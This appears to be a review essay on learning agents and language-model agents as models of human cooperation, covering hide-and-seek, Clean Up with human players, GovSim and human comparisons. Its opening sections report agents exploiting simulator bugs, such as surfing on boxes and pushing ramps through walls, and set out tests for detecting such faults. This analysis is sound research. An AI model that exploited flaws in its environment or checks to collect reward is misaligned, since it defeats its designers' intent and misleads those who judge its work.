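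Surfing and the defence against it are worthless as evidence of what people or robots would do with boxes and ramps. These two unexpected stages depend on the missing reaction force, whereas the four stages the team had expected depend on ordinary facts, such as boxes blocking the view and ramps leading upwards. Without this flaw, the sequence might have stopped at ramp defence, as the researchers had thought it would, or the seekers might have found another way to counter it. Baker and colleagues varied the teams, boxes, walls and rewards, but reported no training without the flaw.

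Other exploits were more clearly faults. Packt Hub repeats OpenAI's list of them. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders removed ramps from the game by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. According to Inverse, they pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, unless the designers penalised them for leaving the play area.

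Taking ramps away from the seekers is a sensible strategy that hiders can carry out in several ways, only one of which relies on a fault in the simulator. They can push a ramp through a solid wall, which is impossible in reality, or lock it at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler world where hiders could lock boxes but not ramps, and these hiders dragged the ramp into their room and then blocked the doors. By contrast, nobody has found a way for a seeker to ride a box without relying on a fault.

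The published version of hide-and-seek includes the penalty for leaving, so its designers repaired the rule that allowed endless running but left the physics that allowed surfing. They had practical reasons to stop the running, since the game is not much use if the hiders leave. But if researchers decide what to repair after seeing the results, they may remove the silly exploits and keep the impressive ones, which would make the agents look more ingenious than they were.

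### Tests for a simulator fault

The most direct test is to change the feature that a strategy seems to depend on. For the bouncing weight, this means shortening the time step. Over ten seconds of simulated time, the false gain in energy is 170% with steps of 0.1 seconds, 65% with steps of 0.05 and 11% with steps of 0.01. A genuine swimming stroke would work about equally well with all three. For box surfing, the test would be to switch off the movement force whenever an agent is not touching the ground.

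Baker and colleagues made a comparable change to the rules in the game where hiders trapped the seekers. The original rules penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation period. When they removed this penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion steps instead of 70 billion, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When they applied the penalty throughout the game, it took 140 billion steps, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. The trap therefore did not depend on the penalty, but it did depend on the rule that seekers cannot move during preparation.

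Johanson and colleagues tested Fruit Market more thoroughly in this way, changing one rule at a time. Garbus and Pollack also varied the rules of the Trading Game.

Randomising the world prevents agents from relying on accidental regularities. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so some of the best networks ignored almost everything they could sense and reversed their last answer. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. Baker and colleagues also randomised hide-and-seek, and the trained agents could cope with slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met in training. But randomisation exposes only flaws that vary from one world to the next. Randomising the walls did not prevent surfing, because agents could push themselves along in mid-air in every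 world.

Rebuilding the world in a second simulator is a stronger test, because two groups of programmers are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Hide-and-seek ran on a single physics engine, MuJoCo. Guo and colleagues came close to this test for Clean Up when they rebuilt it for SocialJax with somewhat different settings. There was a temptation to free-ride in both versions, but a lone cleaner benefited in only one.

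Strategies for robots can be tested in the real world instead of in a second simulator. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones that learned to race in simulation and then flew in reality. Policies trained with sparse rewards for competing transferred more reliably than policies trained with frequent rewards for progress, although both used the same simulator and the same randomisation. In this case, rewarding outcomes did not make the agents more dependent on the simulator's faults.

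Success in the real world is not conclusive either if the conditions never change. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

Repeating the training with different random numbers tests whether a result was luck. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs of their main experiment. A strategy that appears in only half of all runs has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three. Garbus and Pollack needed a fifth run to learn that regular trading pairs do not always form. However, repeating the training would not reveal a bug, because the bug is the same in every run.

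Finally, researchers can write down what they expect before they start. Lehman and colleagues warn of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. It may lead readers to dismiss a genuine surprise. Researchers can also misremember what they expected. OpenAI's team described its predictions for hide-and-seek after seeing the results. A dated list made beforehand would have shown which strategies were unpredicted, though not which ones were faults.

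### Twenty games instead of 25 million

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) reported a new version of hide-and-seek in which the players were copies of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. These agents already had wide knowledge from their training. They saw the world through generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker each reviewed their own play and added notes to a "playbook" that started empty.

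| | Self-play, 2019 | Pretrained agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1–3 on each team, moving at the same time | One hider, then one seeker |
| What they observe | Positions, speeds and sizes of objects | Images |
| What experience changes | The network's weights | Written notes |
| Shelters | After about 25 million games | By round 4, or about 20 games |
| Ramps | After about 100 million games | By round 10, or about 50 games |
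| Later stages | Ramp defence, surfing, surf defence | None reported |

In their summary, Chi and colleagues contrast "just 4 rounds" with the millions of episodes that conventional reinforcement learning needed. The four-round figure applies to shelters but not to ramps. In the paper, they caution that the numbers do not give a direct ratio of efficiency, because the 2019 agents started from random weights, while the new agents already understood objects, tools and geometry.

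The milestones don't match exactly either. One of the new hiders moved a panel to block an entrance for cover, and one of the seekers carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over. The figures come from one recorded run, so they show when a behaviour had appeared once, not how long it usually takes to appear.

Chi and colleagues say that the agents' main challenge was to turn abstract knowledge into physical action, and their examples support this. One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. It probably already knew that ramps help people get over walls, but it had to find out where to put this one. In the terms that Leibo and colleagues use for autocurricula, the agents recalled the strategy and learned its implementation, whereas the 2019 agents had to learn both.

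The agents may also have recalled the forts and ramps of the 2019 experiment, which is well known and may have been described in GPT-6 Astra's training data. Chi and colleagues did not test for this. They print the instructions given to agents in four other worlds but not those for hide-and-seek, so readers cannot check whether the wording hinted at a strategy. A simple control would be to show the model the instructions before its first game and ask which strategies it expects to work. If it names shelters and ramps, they do not count as discoveries when the agents later use them.

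In one of the other worlds, an agent can rely less on recall because it has to find out what an individual dog likes. It has 60 seconds to keep the dog engaged by offering a hand, stroking it or playing with a ball. The score rose from 13 to 19 over four rounds, but each round had only one episode, and general knowledge about dogs may have helped.

OpenSocialJax handles the problem better, because a model cannot have learned its hidden cleaning rules beforehand. A version of hide-and-seek could do the same by giving objects unfamiliar properties, such as a ramp that slides away when an agent steps on it and a panel that lifts whoever touches it. If agents still learned to get over the walls, they would have had to discover how.

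## How well the learners stand in for people

A strategy that passes every test for simulator faults may still be one that people would never use. In social dilemmas, for example, agents that care only about their own reward mostly fail to cooperate, while people often succeed. Hertz and colleagues point out that game theory makes the same wrong prediction when it assumes players are selfish, and that researchers in both fields respond by giving individuals a social motive and checking whether cooperation follows.

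### Envy and guilt

In a learning agent, such a motive takes the form of an *intrinsic reward*, a term that the modeller adds to the agent's own reward and that the simulated world does not pay. One widely used term comes from economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, including those that favour them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended their formula to Markov games. In a group of N, agent i learns from the reward

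uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the reward the simulator has just given the agent, e measures a player's recent rewards, and the sums run over the other players. The α term penalises the agent when others are ahead, and the β term penalises it when it is ahead itself. The researchers compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt.

Players eat their apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would make little sense. Each e is therefore a running total in which older rewards count for less. At every step, the program multiplies the old total by a number below 1 and adds the new reward. If that number is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for 0.35 of its original reward. The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, an agent loses 0.2 per step if its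 total is 4 above every companion's, and 20 per step if its total is 4 below.

Selfish agents did badly in both worlds the researchers tried. Guilt solved the problem in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently did a lot of cleaning, and the group's total harvest was large. Envy did not help there, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, an orchard like the one in Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little. But a single envious agent among five could save the orchard by fining those who took too much, although the group lost a huge amount of reward to the fines.

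When the researchers delayed the penalties for guilt and envy, the benefit disappeared. Agents that overharvest an orchard run out of fruit only much later, whereas guilt or envy comes almost immediately, so the agent can connect it with what it has just done. The taboo on poisonous berries helped agents in the same way.

This intrinsic reward depends on a comparison between agents, not on a physical event, so an agent can lose reward because another agent has eaten an apple on the far side of the map. By specifying agents' preferences about how rewards are shared, the modeller gives up part of the original advantage, though a bonus for cleaning would give up more. The inequity formula does not include the river, and it led to cleaning in one world and fining in the other, so the agents still had to find out what to do about inequality.

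The researchers also tried the formula in small versions of the dictator game, a laboratory exercise where one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%. Selfish agents kept their apples, as theory predicts, while guilty agents gave some away even though this could only lower their reward.

### Too many motives that work

Guilt is only one of several motives that make agents cooperate in Clean Up. In their 2025 study, Hughes and colleagues list others:

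| Motive | What changes the agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Guilt | Having earned more than the others |
| Social value orientation | How close it is to a preferred ratio between its own and others' rewards |
| Reciprocity | How well it matches the others' "niceness" |
| Social influence | How much its actions change what others do next |

All four motives lead to cooperation, so cooperation alone cannot show which of them people have, if any. Sakoda's checkerboard model had the same problem, because different attitudes produced much the same clusters. To tell the motives apart, researchers need a situation in which those motives would lead to different behaviour.

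Hughes and colleagues chose to manipulate anonymity because experimenters can easily hide which player is which but can't remove a participant's sense of guilt. They argue that the motives in the table depend on what other players earn or do, not on who they are, so anonymity should have no effect on those motives, though it should matter a great deal to people who care about their reputation.

### Clean Up with people

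Although Clean Up had become a popular model of human cooperation, Hughes and colleagues say that nobody had tested it with people. They recruited 120 people, with an average age of 21.5, and put them in groups of five. Each group played seven identifiable and seven anonymous episodes of about two minutes each, and half the groups began with the anonymous ones. Participants received £15 plus a score-based bonus of up to £30. Tutorials taught them how pollution affects the apples but called it "dirt" to avoid suggesting that the study was about the environment.

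In identifiable episodes, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In anonymous episodes, the other four players looked alike and participants saw only their own bar.

The artificial agents had an intrinsic reward for reputation:

intrinsic reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The values of α and β were about 2.7 and 0.18, with small differences between agents. An agent one unit below the average loses 2.7 and an agent one unit above it loses 0.18, so the penalty for cleaning less than average is 15 times the penalty for cleaning more. Hughes and colleagues base this on *competitive altruism*, the theory that people compete to be seen as generous. The record of cleaning fades by 3% per step, so it halves in about 23 steps.

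The term is never positive, so an agent still has to eat apples to earn any reward. If nobody cleans, everybody matches the average and nobody is penalised, so the formula does not by itself guarantee a clean river. But untrained agents sometimes clean by chance, and those that have cleaned less then lose reward. For the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to what agents could observe about one another's cleaning.

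| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps of cleaning per group | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Identifiability shifted each of the four measures in the same direction for people as for agents. Their raw scores are not comparable, because people and agents played with different settings and the agents' episodes had half as many steps, but identifiability raised the score by 25% for people and by 78% for agents. When anonymous, the human groups still cleaned 85% as much and earned 80% as many points as when identifiable, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect on people when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation.

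McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had already reported the human data from this experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Hertz and colleagues are referring to that paper when they describe a study that tested a model's predictions on people. All three accounts rest on one experiment with 120 participants.

### How much of the match was built in

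The drop in cooperation among anonymous agents is less impressive than it looks. The agents are motivated by how their own cleaning compares with the group's, and in the anonymous condition the researchers corrupted the information about the group's cleaning. Because that information was mostly noise, the motive would have had less effect.

The formula also contains no identities. It uses only the agent's own record and an average, both of which an agent could know without telling the other players apart. The model therefore tests the effect of seeing what the group contributes, not the effect of being recognisable. The human experiment changed both at once, because identifiable episodes added the colours and the other players' bars. People may have cleaned more because others could see who was slacking, or because they could see others doing their share. Many laboratory experiments have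 found that people cooperate as long as others do. An agent that imitates its companions' niceness might also do worse if noise hid how much they were cleaning, so reciprocity is harder to rule out than Hughes and colleagues suggest.

Participants' questionnaire answers do favour the reputation explanation. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.03 in identifiable episodes and 1.82 in anonymous ones. But they answered after playing, when they might have guessed what the study was about. Running one version with only the bars and another with only the colours would separate the two explanations.

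Hughes and colleagues say that no other model has yet reproduced both results, but they don't claim that none could. They also list a limitation, which is that the importance of cleaning is built into the agents from the start. This is partly fair, because the human players had learned from the tutorials what cleaning does and could see it measured on the screen. But it means that the model cannot explain how a group comes to see cleaning as a duty.

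### Taking turns

How the groups organised the work is a better test of whether the agents behave like people, because the researchers did not build turn-taking into the reputation reward. Hughes and colleagues report that both people and agents took turns instead of dividing the river, and that groups that took turns more earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 29% of what people gained from being identifiable and 47% of what agents gained.

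The agents' score of 0.75 is good evidence of a rota, but the people's score of 0.62 is not. The score is based on how many turns by others come between two turns by the same player:

| Turns in between | Score for that turn | Chance if the order is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 10.2% |
| 4 or more | 1 | 41% |

The last column assumes that each of the five players is equally likely to make any given visit to the river. The average score, weighted by these chances, is 0.59. People scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, about the same as a group that shares the work evenly in no particular order. A group in which some members rarely clean scores lower, so the small rise may mean that more people joined in rather than that they settled on a rota. The evidence that neither people nor agents relied on territories is stronger,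 since both became less territorial when identifiable.

Hughes and colleagues regard turn-taking as the focal point for both people and agents, because it is easier to learn than keeping to territories. Hertz and colleagues describe a similar effect in Allelopathic Harvest, a world where agents plant berries of three colours and all berries grow faster if most are the same colour. Groups settled on bright colours more often than dull ones, because bright pixels have larger numerical values and a network learns faster from them.

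The explanation fits the agents better than the people. Human groups' scores did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition. With only 12 groups in each comparison, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but there was no sign that people gradually discovered turn-taking. They may already have been used to taking turns. Hertz and colleagues note that communities take turns using irrigation water and fishing spots, and that people in laboratory experiments rotate between good and bad locations.

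Each agent learned from 100 million steps, or 69 days of continuous play at the speed people played, while each participant had 28 minutes. If people and agents did settle on the same arrangement, they almost certainly reached it in different ways. An experiment could test this by making turn-taking harder to learn, for instance by adding a long delay before pollution affects the apples. Agents should then take turns less, while people who arrive with the idea of taking turns might still do so.

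### Compared with other models of groups

Researchers could also model a shared river without training neural networks. The main alternatives differ in what the modeller must specify about the individuals.

| Method | What the modeller specifies | How behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agent model | Decision rules | As the rules allow, often not at all |
| Evolutionary game theory | Strategies and their payoffs | Successful strategies spread, usually by imitation |
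| Simplified learning equations | A few actions and an equation for learning | Better actions become more likely |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Senses, basic actions, motives and a learning algorithm | Trial and error |

Rule-based models can include rivers, orchards and many kinds of people, but *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) mentions the familiar "garbage-in-garbage-out" complaint about models with too many adjustable settings and rules not derived from data or theory. Learning agents leave the modeller less freedom, because a rule persists only if it earns reward. But the modeller still has free choices to make, such as the size of the network and the values of α and β.

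Models in evolutionary game theory usually have no map, and a strategy spreads because individuals copy those who do well. As Barfuss and colleagues point out, copying assumes that people can see both what others do and how well it works for them, and that everyone has the same idea of success. A farmer upstream cannot simply copy one downstream. These models also leave out practice, so they could not have shown that a pointless taboo helps agents learn to enforce a useful one. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces imitation with individual learning in models of reputation. It finds that a reputation mechanism alone is not enough to make agents cooperate, but that it can work when combined with intrinsic rewards, as it did in Clean Up.

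Barfuss and colleagues, who include two of the authors of the Clean Up study, recommend a compromise. They keep the idea of learning from reward but average out all the randomness, which leaves an equation:

new probability of an action = old probability × exp(η × δ) / Z

Here δ is how much better the action turns out than expected, averaged over everything that might happen. The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time, δ is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and η is 0.5. After one update, it cooperates 62% of the time. Closely related equations describe how each type's share of an evolving population changes.

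Their example has two players and a world with two states. In the prosperous state, each player gains by defecting, but each defector adds 0.1 to the chance that the world collapses at that step. In the degraded state, both lose 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is only 1% per step. Barfuss and colleagues ran the equation from 250 random starting points for each value of the discount factor γ:

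- Below about 0.7, the players always end up defecting.
- Above about 0.85, they always end up cooperating.
- In between, the outcome depends on how cooperative they are at the start.

If γ rises slowly while the players learn, they switch to cooperation at about 0.83, and if it then falls, they keep cooperating until about 0.7. Two equally far-sighted societies can therefore behave differently because of their pasts. More far-sighted agents were more aggressive in the 2017 apple-gathering game, but there the delayed effect was the benefit of removing a rival, whereas here it is the damage from defection.

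Finding these thresholds in Clean Up would mean training a new population for every value of γ and every starting point. Two runs of the simple model appeared to settle after about 180 steps, hardly changed for another 200, and then switched to very different strategies. A researcher who stops a computationally demanding simulation when the curves look flat could therefore report a temporary pause as the outcome.

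This clarity has drawbacks. The modeller again supplies "cooperate" as an action, so the players have no strategies to discover. Averaging also removes the randomness in learning, which comparisons with full simulations show can greatly help cooperation. For Clean Up, a simple public goods game could have represented the effect of anonymity on *how much* people contribute, but not a choice between taking turns and dividing the river, so the more demanding model is worth using for that question.

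### Language models in place of learners

People who can talk to each other cooperate much better, even if nobody can enforce their promises. Hertz and colleagues say that no multi-agent reinforcement learning model explains why. They also stress that an agent starting from random weights is very unlike a person with a lifetime of experience. Language models appear to solve both problems, since they can talk and have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

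*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for building societies of such agents. An agent receives a description of its situation and writes what it intends to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". A program called the game master, after the narrator in Dungeons & Dragons, determines what happens and describes the result. It also tracks quantities the researcher wants to measure, such as each agent's money, and can stop an agent from spending more than it has.

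Each agent has a memory of its simulated past. To choose an action, it can answer three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The designers took these questions from work on how people make decisions.

None of these questions is about reward. Events still have consequences, but no learning procedure adjusts the agents to earn more from them, and Vezhnevets and colleagues state that Concordia's agents are not reinforcement learners. The designer still does not need to know the payoffs of joint strategies, but for a different reason. The payoffs in Clean Up follow from readable rules, while those in Concordia may depend on which outcomes are plausible according to a language model. If a simulated town runs out of water, the cause may be the townspeople's behaviour, or the game master may have followed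 the usual pattern of such stories. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by having the game master use an ordinary simulator for the physical parts of the world.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which is closer to the older experiments on shared resources. Language models play fishers sharing a lake, shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners whose production pollutes. Each fisher decides how many tons to catch in a month, and then the group discusses the situation. If they catch too much, the fish die out.

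Agents in GovSim can talk to each other but don't move around. A fisher's decision is a single number, as in a laboratory game, so agents can guard a patch of the lake or take turns at the best spot only by agreeing to it in words. Researchers can also influence the result through the instructions. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version that tells each agent how much everyone can take before the stock begins to shrink. In a lake with 100 tons of fish, where the remaining fish increase by a quarter each month, five fishers could take 4 tons each. The learning agents in the orchard had to discover such limits by overharvesting for hundreds of episodes. Researchers can reasonably give agents the number to test whether they will respect a known limit, but that version can't test whether the agents would have found the limit themselves.

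*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with groups of three and five fishers, and all the fishers in a group are copies of one language model. This is sensible in an experiment about relationships, because differences in ability cannot confuse the result. But as a model of a fishing village, it leaves out much of the variety between people.

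### Averages that match and individuals that do not

A direct comparison with people suggests that this lack of variety is a general problem. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player got 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a neighbour who defected, whatever the player did. Players therefore had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear.

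The researchers first tried nine language models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The models cooperated at very different rates, so a researcher who picked one without checking could have got almost any result. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate came closest to the human data. Its cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups.

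The match was much worse for individual behaviour than for the averages. The table shows how often individuals cooperated and how much they differed, measured by the standard deviation. In the shuffled versions, neighbours changed every round.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| Uneven network | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |
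| Grid, shuffled | 29% | 21 points | 24% | 5 points |
| Uneven network, shuffled | 32% | 21 points | 36% | 9 points |

People differed from one another far more than the copies of Llama 4 did, except in the fixed uneven network, where some players had two neighbours and others up to 16. Some of the variety there may have come from the players' different positions. Giving the models different personas or varying the randomness of their answers did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random, some of the ups and downs looked more human, but the remaining models still responded to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

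The researchers chose Llama 4 because its average was close to the human one, so that rough agreement is weak evidence that it behaves like people. Its lack of variety is more informative, and a second model, Qwen 3, also lacked variety. Developers train models to be capable and helpful, but people in experiments are often neither, so newer models will not necessarily be closer to people.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and each found at least one measurable difference. GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game. In a guessing game where players try to anticipate the average guess, several models used more sophisticated reasoning than people and came closer to the Nash equilibrium. In auctions for something of uncertain value, GPT-4 overpaid when it won, as people do. Because the differences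 vary in direction, a researcher cannot correct for them with one adjustment, such as making every model a little more selfish.

The same standard applies to agents that learn from reward. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues recommend comparing three things with human data: the group's average over time, the differences between individuals, and how individuals respond to what others have just done. The Clean Up study compared group scores, cleaning, turn-taking and territories. The researchers gave agents slightly different values of α and β to represent differences between people, but they did not check whether the agents differed from one another as much as the participants did, or whether an individual agent reacted as a person would when a companion stopped cleaning. They recorded what agents and participants did at every step, so they could make both comparisons without another experiment.
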